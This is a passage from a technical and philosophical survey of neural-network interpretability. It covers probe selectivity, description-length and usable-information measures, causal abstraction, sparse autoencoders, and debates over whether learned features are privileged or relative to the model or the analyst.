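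Their other example shows that a linear probe can also combine features itself, as with the AND of two features earlier. If a layer has one direction for "red" and another for "triangle", and each text describes a single shape, a threshold on the sum of the two readings detects red triangles perfectly, even though the layer hasn't combined the two properties. The probe would give a false positive on a text that describes a red circle and a blue triangle.

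Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn by memorisation. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, from 45 possible tags, using vectors from ELMo, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the rest of the sentence. For their *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in all sentences, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb everywhere. Grammar does not help to predict these tags, and a probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

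| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was only 0.1 points more accurate than the affine probe on the real tags, but 21.6 points more accurate on the random ones, so its success on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo than the affine probe's. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by switching off random units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

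Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The affine probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to access there.

That explanation also points to a weakness of control tasks. If a layer has a linear probe for the identity of each word, a weighted sum of these probe vectors gives a linear probe for any assignment of numbers to words, including a random one. High accuracy on the control task may therefore come from the layer instead of the probe's capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised this objection after its own method reached 74% on random tags. Its method was the least selective in the comparison when measured with control tasks, but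 the paper's other tests had suggested that it was the most selective.

### Counting the effort

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activation vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A label with probability ½ takes 1 bit, and one with probability 0.99 takes about 0.014 bits.

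Bob does not start with a trained probe, so the total must include the bits needed to give him one. In the *online code*, Alice first sends 0.1% of the labels without using a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on these labels and use them to encode and decode the next batch. They repeat this with larger and larger training sets until Bob has all the labels. Later batches take few bits if the probe can learn a simple rule from a few examples. The number of bits per label falls more slowly if the probe has to memorise a separate tag for every word. Voita and Titov also used a *variational code*, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights.

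Voita and Titov (2020) repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a probe that has two hidden layers. On the first layer, the accuracies for real and random tags were fairly close, at 97.5% and 91.9%, but the online code took 96 kilobits to encode the real tags and 515 to encode the random ones. The variational code gave similar results, at 85 and 470 kilobits.

The two measures gave conflicting results in the layer below, where each word has the same vector in every sentence. Accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), which makes selectivity negative, because a random tag depends only on the word, while the real tag of a word like "love" depends on the sentence. The real tags still took fewer bits to send (173 kilobits, against 302 for the random tags). Description length also varied less than accuracy when Voita and Titov changed the size of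 the probe.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They say the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between the activations and the feature, which is the number of bits by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the feature. A probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information. For example, an evenly balanced yes/no feature has 1 bit of uncertainty. If a probe's average cross-entropy loss is 0.2 bits per label, the activations contain at least 0.8 bits of information about the feature. A better probe with a loss of 0.1 bits raises the bound to 0.9 bits, so they argue that researchers should use the best probe they can find. They also think it is a false choice to ask whether the representation encodes the structure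 or the probe has merely learned the task.

However, the same reasoning makes probing for total information almost pointless. Activations are a function of the text, so they cannot contain more information about a feature than the text itself. If every text has a different activation vector, the activations contain exactly as much, even in an untrained network. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that probing "may not be a well grounded enterprise at all" in this sense, and call for a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

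They also compared BERT, a language model that computes each token's vector from the whole sentence, with a baseline that kept only the word's identity. BERT's estimated information about parts of speech was higher than the baseline's in only five of eleven languages. In theory, discarding context can never add information, so the other six results reflect imperfect probes. For grammatical relations between words, BERT did better in every language they analysed, but by at most 12%.

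A definition of extractable information already existed. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed measuring information relative to a family V of permitted predictors. The *usable information* that X provides about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y) is the smallest average number of bits that a predictor in V needs to encode Y without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the smallest average number when it can see X. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted, encrypted message that contains a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, almost none of which is usable by someone who cannot break the code.

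The same effect occurs in a layer with two neurons that hold the yes/no features z₁ and z₂. Suppose all four combinations are equally common, and Y is 1 if exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise. The two activations determine Y, so they contain 1 bit of information about it. But the best affine predictor gives both values of Y a probability of ½ on every input, so the usable information for affine predictors is zero. If a neuron in the next layer computes Y, the usable information there is 1 bit. Computation can therefore increase usable information, even though it cannot increase mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the same contrast in highly non-linear representations, which can have high total information but low usable information.

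If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information, and the strongest probe is the right choice. For affine predictors of a numerical feature with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, usable information is proportional to R², the share of the feature's variance that a linear regression explains. Researchers who disagree about probe strength therefore partly disagree about which quantity to measure. Affine predictors are a natural choice for studying what information one neuron in the next layer could use, but their success does not show that any neuron uses it.

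### The wrong label

The Othello network shows how a probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong feature. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the first researchers to study the network could find the state of the board only with non-linear probes, which suggested a non-linear representation. Nanda and colleagues then changed the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours". Lee and colleagues report that linear probes reached 99% accuracy on the new labels at the fourth of seven layers, up from at most 75% on the old ones.

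A little algebra explains the difference. Let o be 1 if a stone belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if Black moves next and −1 if White does. Then o × t gives the stone's colour, 1 for black and −1 for white. If the layer holds o and t in separate directions, no linear probe can compute their product, because a threshold on a linear reading can classify at most three of the four combinations of o and t correctly.

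On positions where Black moves next, though, t is always 1, and colour and ownership agree. A linear probe trained and tested only on those positions would have predicted colour as accurately as ownership. The set of inputs can therefore determine whether a label seems to fit the representation.

A probe can also succeed with the wrong label, if the label agrees with the network's feature on the test set. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for "is a politician". If the data consist only of the names of politicians and other people, the probe may detect political content in general. If the non-politicians are replaced with random tokens, it may detect people in general. The choice of negative examples determines which alternatives the test can rule out.

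One of their experiments shows that a high score can be misleading. They found a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of titles that the neuron detects, and its maximum is 1.) Yet paper titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activations. The rest were on section titles, which barely affected the score because they are rare among randomly chosen tokens from outside paper titles.

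The two components of F1, precision and recall, can help researchers find a better label for a neuron. If a neuron detects nearly all examples of a feature but also many other things, it may represent a more general property. If its detections are nearly all correct but it misses many examples, it may represent a more specific one. Gurnee and colleagues probed for verbs in a model with 6.9 billion parameters and found a neuron that was active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. A researcher who adjusts labels this way needs fresh test data, because trying enough labels will eventually produce a good score by chance.

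### Recoverable but unused

Suppose a layer has two neurons and every weight from the second neuron to the next layer is zero. A probe can read the second neuron perfectly, but changing its value has no effect on the network's output. Lee and colleagues therefore call their condition on a probe's average loss *representation formation* and define *representation use* separately. Use also requires that when a researcher alters the activation vector as if the feature had changed, the model's output changes accordingly.

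Without an intervention, a probe's success might be due to a common cause. Joshi and colleagues consider a layer whose activations accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request. If an earlier layer encodes another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal, altering the probed layer might not change whether the model refuses.

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) measured how often networks form a feature without using it, in networks trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity instead of text. It covered three networks, five clinical tasks and 63 features that clinicians and neuroscientists had already defined, such as the strength of particular brain rhythms. Affine probes recovered the feature in 847 of the 945 combinations of network, task and feature. For each recovered feature, the researchers then removed the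 directions correlated with it from the activations and let the rest of the network run as usual. In 648 cases, performance on the clinical task fell significantly, and by more than when they removed random directions. In the other 199 cases, almost a quarter of those recovered, the test found no evidence that the network used the feature.

Neither result is conclusive for an individual feature. The removed directions can also carry other features correlated with the target, so a drop in performance may be due to losing one of those. If performance does not fall, the network may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off individual neurons that respond to facts about people, such as their occupation, the model's answers changed very little, perhaps because other neurons held the same information or because the model had computed the fact earlier.

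Their results for neurons that respond to French text were clearer, but they too depended on the model's size. Setting one such neuron to zero increased prediction loss on French text by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Both neurons affected the output, but these figures do not measure how much of each model's knowledge of French depends on them.

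### Matching a network to an algorithm

*Causal abstraction*, which Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks, tests a more detailed claim about how a network uses information. The researcher proposes an algorithm and checks whether changing a part of the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm.

In an example task, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm computes two variables, u and v, which record whether the first and second pairs match, respectively. It then answers "yes" if u and v are equal. For the input (cat, cat; dog, bird), u is true and v is false, so the answer is "no". If we replace u with its value from another input whose first pair doesn't match, u and v are both false, and the answer becomes "yes".

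To make the corresponding change in the network, the researcher needs to know where it stores u. Suppose the proposed location is a direction given by a vector b of length 1. If h and h* are the activation vectors for the first and second inputs, the new vector is

h′ = h + (⟨b, h*⟩ − ⟨b, h⟩)b.

This swap replaces h's reading along b with that of h* and leaves everything orthogonal to b unchanged. The network then continues from h′. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Distributed alignment search learns the direction, or larger subspace, that gives the highest accuracy.

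Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the definition of causal abstraction allows the variable to correspond not just to a direction but to a coordinate after any reversible transformation of the activations, however complicated. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, some transformation perfectly aligns any network with any algorithm that gives the same answers on ordinary inputs, even if their intermediate steps are completely different.

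The proof relies on the same freedom that lets an unrestricted probe act as a lookup table. If every input has its own activation vector, a complicated enough transformation can assign each vector the value of u that the algorithm gives its input. After a swap, the transformation must convert the new coordinates back into an activation vector that leads to the right output. To ensure that such a vector exists, Sutter and colleagues assume that the later layers can produce every possible output.

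Their experiments suggest that this is also a practical problem. With non-linear transformations, they reached over 80% interchange-intervention accuracy on randomly initialised networks for a task like the one with two pairs. They then tested language models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". Accuracy reached 100% in randomly initialised models, which had learned nothing about language. The alignments also worked on small trained models that could not do the task.

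Restricting the transformations to linear ones prevents this, because a linear map cannot reassign the value of u for each input separately. But with this restriction, the test will fail if the network stores any of the algorithm's variables non-linearly, even if the network follows the algorithm exactly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a level of complexity between these extremes.

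A partial remedy is to apply the same family of transformations to an untrained network, much as Hewitt and Liang compared real tags with random ones. An alignment that works equally well on the trained and untrained networks is not evidence about what training produced. Sutter and colleagues also found that the transformations needed for perfect alignment became simpler as training progressed, so the complexity of an alignment may be informative even when its accuracy is not.

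### Beyond the tested texts

A probe can fail on a new kind of text even if the network represents the feature perfectly. Suppose "about dogs" and "is a question" have the representation vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), but every text about dogs in the training set is a question, and every other text is a statement about something else. Any probe vector whose entries add up to 1 then fits the training texts exactly, including the correct one, (1, 0). Many training methods favour short vectors, and the shortest one that fits is (½, ½). On new texts, this probe returns ½ for both a statement about dogs and a question about cakes, so it cannot distinguish them.

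Joshi and colleagues explain that researchers cannot test whether two properties, such as sentiment and topic, vary independently unless they observe cases in which one changes without the other. More texts in which the two change together would not help. Joshi and colleagues add that interventions that work on benchmarks often fail when the inputs change.

If researchers suspect a particular shortcut, they can design a control for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning, to predict whether inserting an activation vector elsewhere would lead the model to the right answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a vector's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors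 from the same position. This shuffling keeps the success rate at each position the same but removes any other connection between the labels and the activations.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5. All 50 probes at the layers they focused on scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore cannot explain all of the probes' performance, although the control does not rule out other shortcuts.

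The EEG study split its recordings by person, so nobody in the test set was also in the training set. This ruled out a different shortcut, in which a probe succeeds just by recognising individuals.

A probe's detections can become much less reliable when the feature becomes rarer, even if the probe's error rates stay the same. Suppose a probe detects 95% of texts with a feature and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If half of the texts have the feature, about 99% of the flagged texts have it. If only one text in 1,000 has the feature, about 9% of the flagged texts do.

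A probe's success can also depend on how common a fact is in the model's training data. Merullo and colleagues (2025), cited by Lee and colleagues, tested whether a linear map could turn a model's representation of a subject, such as a country, into that of a related object, such as its capital. The map tended to work for pairs that often occurred together in the training data and to fail for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. Success on famous examples may therefore be weak evidence that a probe would work on obscure ones.

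### Stating a claim that can fail

The claim that "the Othello network represents the board" is too vague to test. A testable claim about formation would be that an affine probe on the fourth layer of a particular network classifies squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" with at least 98% accuracy on new games from a stated collection. The claim should also include the number of games used to train the probe and the margin by which the probe must outperform the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

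To support a claim that a network uses the information a probe reads, a researcher needs to specify an intervention and predict its effect. For example, she could replace the reading for one square with the reading for the opposite owner, and predict that the network's preferred moves will be legal on the altered board in at least 90% of cases. She should choose the threshold before running the test, and compare the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction.

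Joshi and colleagues would also ask her to state which hypotheses the evidence cannot distinguish. For example, if she tested only positions with Black to move, she could not tell whether the network represents ownership or colour. Testing one set of positions with White to move could then show which label is wrong.

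## Whether features exist independently of a model

The statement that features exist independently of any model can mean three different things:

- *Existence*: someone could define the function z without mentioning a model.
- *Privilege*: the data, or the world that the data describe, single out some functions, so that any good enough learner comes to represent them.
- *Representation*: a particular model lets a probe recover z within ε on a set of texts S.

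Garg and colleagues assert that features exist independently of a model, because they treat a feature's value as depending only on the text. This is hard to dispute for a function such as "is a question", which has a value for every sentence written before the first language model. But this standard for existence is easy to meet, because every patternless assignment of numbers to texts also meets it.

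Representation is relative to a model, because the definition of recovery includes the model's activations, f(ℓ). Suppose one model deletes all punctuation before it processes a text. "You left." and "You left?" then have the same activation vector, so no probe can recover "is a question" within an ε of ½ or less on a set that contains both. A probe may be able to recover the same function on the same set from the activations of a model that keeps the question mark.

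The dispute is over whether some functions are privileged, meaning that there is a fixed list of functions that every good enough learner represents. The theorems of Garg and colleagues don't settle this, because they concern how many functions a layer can hold, whichever functions those are. Peng and colleagues argue that a fixed stock of features does underlie a model's representations.

A claim that some functions are privileged also has to specify which probes are allowed, because unrestricted probes can act as lookup tables, which would make all functions equally privileged.

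Some functions of the text are privileged in the modest sense that an accurate language model can hardly avoid encoding them. A language model computes its next-token probabilities from its last activation vector, so if two models both predict text accurately, a probe can recover from either of them how much likelier "Paris" is than "Rome" as the next word. Researchers use identifiability theorems to try to extend such guarantees to other functions. The controversial cases are functions like "is about dogs", which the model never has to output.

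### Arguments for privilege

The definition of features by what large networks reliably represent suggests the following argument:

1. Separately trained networks develop neurons for the same properties, such as curves in images.
2. A network with too few neurons for all these properties stores them in superposition, and so imitates a larger network that has a neuron for each.
3. Therefore, the properties to which large enough networks reliably dedicate neurons are also the ones that smaller networks represent.

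The second premise is a hypothesis from Elhage and colleagues that real networks noisily simulate larger, sparser ones. In their toy networks, the made-up list of features was the "ground truth" of the model, so data can single out certain functions. Nobody knows whether such a list underlies ordinary text.

The definition also requires the set of features to stabilize as networks grow. Suppose that a network has a neuron for dogs, a larger one replaces it with a neuron for each breed, and a still larger one has a neuron for each individual dog. If every neuron were eventually replaced in this way, no function would have a neuron in all networks above some size, and the definition would yield no features. Larger networks may plausibly add neurons for breeds while keeping the one for dogs, since many tasks require only the general category, but this is not guaranteed. In the toy SAE described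 earlier, the "animal" latent became inactive on texts about dogs once another latent covered them.

A broader argument for privilege is based on universality. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports that Bereska and Gavves distinguished two versions. Under strong universality, all models necessarily converge on the same fundamental computational primitives. Under weak universality, features depend on the task, data and architecture, and models that share these converge on similar solutions. The related natural abstraction hypothesis adds that the shared representations resemble human concepts.

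The best-known argument for a strong version is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024:

1. As networks become more capable, their representations become more similar, even between networks for images and networks for text.
2. The best explanation is that they all approximate the structure of the same world.
3. Therefore, the world determines what a good enough network represents.

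*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) challenges the first premise. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger and colleagues found that model size and the way researchers combine scores across layers can inflate measures of similarity. They corrected for this by estimating the scores that randomly re-paired inputs would produce. After the correction, the upward trend in global similarity largely disappeared. Models still increasingly agreed on which inputs are nearest neighbours, but not on the distances between them. These results support a more limited kind of convergence.

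The second premise has a rival explanation. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) attributes the similarity of language and vision models to overlapping demands, since both must capture the same coarse causal structure to perform well. On this pragmatist account, models with different purposes can reach different, equally valid solutions. A realist would instead see any departure from the common representation as incomplete learning.

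*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reports that Huh and colleagues compared their hypothesis to *convergent realism*, the view that successful scientific theories progressively reveal the structure of the world. Larry Laudan objected to that view in 1981, arguing that theories can succeed while being wrong about what exists. The caloric theory of heat, for instance, explained many observations by positing a fluid that does not exist. Networks might likewise converge on a representation that is useful but wrong about what exists.

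There is also no consensus on what the networks are supposed to converge to, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) acknowledges, even though it considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming. Huh and colleagues name P(Z), the probability distribution of the events that cause our observations, as the target. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a probability distribution is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. A more precise candidate is a table of similarities between observations, based on how much more often each pair occurs together than expected by chance.

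Even perfect agreement on such a table would not establish which functions are features. Suppose two models have activation vectors of the same dimension, and the inner product for every pair of texts is the same in both models. One model's vectors are then a rotation or reflection of the other's, so every linear probe for one model has an equally accurate counterpart for the other. If "cat" and "car" are linearly accessible in both models, so are "cat plus car" and "cat minus car". The models share a whole space of accessible functions, and the table gives no basis for choosing "cat" and "car" as the features over their sum and difference.

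*The Concept of Representation in ML* also raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Correlation alone cannot show whether a vehicle represents "cat" and is sometimes mistaken, or represents "cat-shaped thing" correctly. Several models could share this ambiguity if they learned from similar data, so their agreement would support the claim that some function is privileged, but not that it is the function named in the researcher's label.

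### Features relative to the model

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) accepts that networks represent many features as directions, but doubts that they represent all or nearly all features this way, or that each direction stands for a concept people can understand in isolation.

He first argues that the world may not divide into simple concepts. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and it is unclear whether "greyhound" is simpler. A network that handles three colours and three shapes could have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, or nine, one for each combination. If there is no natural list of concepts, a network cannot be approximating one.

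This argument is stronger against the claim that features are simple concepts than against the claim that some functions are privileged, because good learners might all arrive at the same functions even if those functions were complicated and had no names. But anyone who gives up the first claim and keeps the second must find something else that selects the functions, such as the statistics of the data or the way networks learn.

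Smith's second argument adapts Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use:

1. What a direction means depends on how the rest of the network uses it.
2. A direction can have different uses in different contexts, and some uses may not correspond to any property of the input.
3. Therefore, a function of the input does not, on its own, give the meaning of a direction.

To support the second premise, Smith describes SAE latents in small Pythia language models. On sentences with relative clauses, several latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Judging by the texts that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset, they seemed to have more specific roles. The definition of recovery accounts for part of this example, since it allows a latent to recover grammatical number on one set of texts but not on a larger set. But it does not explain why the network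 uses the latent for number in the first set.

His other example is a program's loop counter, a variable that records how many times the program has repeated a procedure. A network might contain such a counter, and Smith argues that it would not correspond to any feature of the input or output. One would have to understand the procedure to understand the counter.

The function definition covers the counter for some loops but not others. Suppose a network finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by Euclid's method, which divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is 0. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the method takes three steps. For 50 and 25, it takes one. If a direction in a late layer holds the number of steps, its value depends only on the text, because the same text always produces the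 same activations. The counter is therefore a feature in Garg and colleagues' sense, and a researcher can test a probe for it.

A second network might instead subtract the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. For 48 and 18, it would give the same answer, 6, but take four steps, so its counter is a different function. Like "this model will refuse", the phrase "the number of steps so far" specifies a feature only once we know which network, or at least which algorithm, it refers to.

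If the loop runs a fixed number of times on every text, the counter at each layer is constant across texts. It still meets the definition, but a probe that ignores the activations recovers it perfectly, so recovering it is no evidence that the network has a counter. If the function could depend on the layer as well as the text, its value would still vary only with the layer.

The definition can therefore capture the counter's values but not how the network uses them. Two directions that always hold the same number correspond to the same function, even if the network uses one to stop the loop and never uses the other. This supports Smith's point about meaning but does not refute the claim that features exist independently of a model. It also gives a reason to doubt that some features are privileged, because training rewards the correct answer and not a particular way of reaching it. A defender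 could reply that one method may be so much easier to learn that almost every network learns it.

Smith says he does not know whether language models contain such counters. He thinks a feature for "the nth item in a list" does not qualify, because the model can count the items already in the text. But he would be surprised if every internal variable could be interpreted in terms of inputs and outputs, unless transformers can perform only shallow computations.

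His third argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and *tacit* representation. A chess player might look up an internal statement of how knights move, or might just have habits that produce legal knight moves. In the second case, the player knows the rule tacitly. The chess program AlphaZero might select one move over another because of a search 200 moves deep, without representing the reasons anywhere except in the search as a whole.

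The preferred move is still a function of the board position, and the program must represent its decision somewhere to act on it. Smith accepts this, but distinguishes the decision from the reasons for it. If he is right, a researcher could list every function that probes recover from a network and still not know how the network reaches its decisions.

### Features relative to the analyst

Several lists of features can fit the same activations, even for a single network. For example, a network might have to identify blue eggs ("bleggs"), blue cubes ("blubes"), red eggs ("reggs") and red cubes ("rubes"). One layer has a neuron for red and a neuron for cube, and the next layer combines them to choose the name. A researcher examines the network on twenty images.

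She could describe the layer with two property features, "red" and "cube". She could also use four object features, one for each kind of object, or twenty features, one for each image. All of these are functions of the input, so they all exist in the sense of Garg and colleagues. They are also closely related. For example, "red" is the sum of "regg" and "rube".

An SAE need not choose the list that matches the neurons. Suppose that its decoder vectors have length 1 and that the four kinds of object are equally common. The sparsity penalty depends on the sum of the latents' values:

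| Object | Activation vector | Sum with property latents | Sum with object latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blegg | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Blube | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Regg | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Rube | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |

The activations of the property latents sum to 1 on average. With three object latents (bleggs need none), the average is 0.85, because the rube needs only one latent, in the direction (1, 1), instead of two. Both SAEs rebuild every vector exactly, so the penalty favours the object latents, even though the network stores colour and shape separately. If the images also differ in other ways, such as how furry or translucent the objects are, a wide enough SAE could rebuild them more accurately with one latent per image. Smith mentions Leo Gao's similar observation that an SAE of unlimited width could learn a separate latent for every data point.

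The argument for features as relative to the analyst is then:

1. Several lists of features describe the network correctly on the images under study.
2. The activations on those images do not determine which list is the right one.
3. Therefore, the choice of list comes from the analyst, including her choice of SAE.

A critic can reply that the lists are equivalent only on the original images and lead to different predictions about new images and interventions. A researcher who had seen no rubes could still have predicted their activation vector from the property features, by adding the vectors for "red" and "cube" to get (1, 1), but could not have predicted it from the object features. The property features also predict that adding the "red" vector turns a blegg into a regg and a blube into a rube.

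This reply works well for a simple network with two neurons. In a realistic network, fur and translucency might shift the activations for each kind of object, so the vectors for "red" and "cube" would only approximately predict the activations for a rube. Object features could then reconstruct the known images more accurately, while property features could generalise better to new ones. Object features could also be more useful to a researcher who wants to check the network's behaviour case by case, as software testers do when they divide inputs into classes that a program should treat alike.

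Williams and colleagues defend this kind of pluralism. They compare networks to organisms, which biologists explain in terms of organs, cells or molecules without treating any one level as the only real one. SAEs of different sizes split features more or less finely, and Williams and colleagues point out that this is a problem, as researchers often assume, only if there is a unique correct decomposition. They still consider some lists better than others, since a decomposition should support prediction, intervention and causal understanding. The list with one feature per image does badly by this standard because it can't be used to predict anything about a twenty-first image.

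### Real patterns and other philosophical positions

Dennett's idea of *real patterns* falls between the view that there is one correct list of features and the view that the analyst can choose them freely. *Patterns, Pragmatism, and Mild Realism* (Cojocariu, 2025) summarises his account, on which patterns are real when they help us compress and predict information. Norton Nelkin disagreed, holding that patterns are interpretive constructs and not features of the world.

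For the four kinds of object, Dennett's criterion favours "red" and "cube" if colour and shape account for all the variation, because two vectors then describe everything. If fur and translucency also matter, the longer list of object features may be worth its extra length. Which description is better depends on how much error the analyst will tolerate, but her opinion does not affect how well each list compresses the activations.

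Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, apply the idea of real patterns to linguistics and language models. They argue that a pattern can be explanatory even if it does not correspond neatly to any single mechanism. They compare this to belief. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, so probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to a belief. Grammatical categories might be real in the same way, in brains and in networks. Futrell and Mahowald therefore expect interpretability to give less clean answers than some of their commentators expect about which algorithms a model uses.

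On this view, a function could be real as a pattern in a model's behaviour even if no linear probe recovers it from any one layer. A feature could therefore be real without being represented in the sense Garg and colleagues define. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, also give priority to behaviour. They consider mappings from directions or circuits to states such as beliefs and desires too fragile.

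Other philosophers place more weight on what is inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. They require mechanistic explanations to be "ontic", meaning composed of real, physical entities. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, hold that a model has conceptual understanding when it forms features as directions. Both positions require real vehicles inside a given network but don't require a second network to have the same ones, so they support realism about representation without settling the question of privilege.

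*Use and usability* (2026) finds so many legitimate notions of representation across the sciences that there is much less point in asking which of them is *really* representation. We can still ask whether a system has the structure that a particular theory attributes to it. For features, we do this by stating the probe, the error and the texts, and then testing the claim.

### What each view predicts about repeated training runs

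*Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) proposes that if networks discover real patterns, we should expect convergence across architectures. The prediction is less simple for Dennett's kind of real pattern, because networks could share a pattern while producing it by different mechanisms. The table shows what each view predicts if researchers retrain a model, change its training conditions, or retrain only the SAE.

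| View | Same data and architecture, new model seed | Different data, task or architecture | Same model, new SAE seed or size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence alone | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Strong universality | The same features, with fewer exceptions as models improve | The same features | Good enough SAEs find the same list |
| Weak universality or pragmatism | Similar features, although equally good solutions may differ | Features differ where the demands differ | No definite prediction |
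| Relative to the model | Many input properties recur, but internal variables such as counters may differ | Larger differences in internal variables | No reason to expect a complete, stable list |
| Relative to the analyst | Agreement depends on the labels and the method | Agreement depends on the labels and the method | The list can change although the model has not |
| Real patterns | Functions that compress and predict well recur, but their mechanisms may differ | The same functions recur where they remain useful | Several lists may work about equally well |

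Researchers cannot easily distinguish strong from weak universality by changing only the model's seed, since both predict broad agreement. They would also have to change the data or the task. Retraining only the SAE tests more directly how much the features depend on the analyst, because any difference between the resulting feature lists must come from the SAE. In comments on his essay, Smith said that strong versions of the linear representation hypothesis seem to predict a set of "ground truth" features on which good enough SAEs should converge. He knew of no evidence for this at the time, even in toy models.

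The results also depend on whether researchers compare latents or probes. Suppose a linear probe recovers "is a question" to within 0.1 in all ten training runs, but SAEs have a matching latent in only four. The probe results would be evidence that all ten models represent the function, even though the missing latents would count against the claim that SAEs reveal a fixed list of features.

Even if probes for "is a question" succeeded in all ten runs, that would not show that the data single out this function, because the researcher chose it before training the probes. If "cat" and "car" were linearly accessible in every run, probes for "cat plus car" would succeed in every run too. To support the claim that some functions are privileged, researchers need a method that selects functions without relying on the researchers' labels and selects the same ones in every run.

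## When two networks must carry the same features

Suppose that two networks process the same texts, and that a single invertible matrix M turns the first network's activation vectors into the second's, so that f₂(ℓ) = M f₁(ℓ) for every text ℓ. If the probe vector b recovers a feature from the first network, then M⁻ᵀb, the transposed inverse of M times b, recovers it from the second, because

⟨M⁻ᵀb, f₂(ℓ)⟩ = ⟨b, M⁻¹f₂(ℓ)⟩ = ⟨b, f₁(ℓ)⟩.

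The two probes return the same number for every text, so if the first (ε, S)-recovers a feature, the second does too.

For example, suppose the first network has one neuron for "cat" and one for "happy". Its representation vectors are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its probe vectors are the same as its representation vectors. Let M add the second entry to the first, turning (x, y) into (x + y, y). The result is the two-neuron network from the earlier cat example, with representation vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) and probe vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1).

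In general, M turns the matrix A of representation vectors into MA, and the matrix B of probe vectors into M⁻ᵀB. The matrix BᵀA stays the same, because (M⁻ᵀB)ᵀMA = BᵀM⁻¹MA = BᵀA, so every feature interferes with every probe as before. The angles between representation vectors and the role of each neuron can change. In the example, the first neuron responds only to cats in one network, but to cats and happiness in the other. A researcher who catalogued neurons or compared angles would conclude that the networks differ, while one who trained linear probes could recover the same features from both. The lengths of the probe vectors can also change. The cat probe's length grows from 1 to √2 in the example, so a disturbance outside the listed features can shift its reading further.

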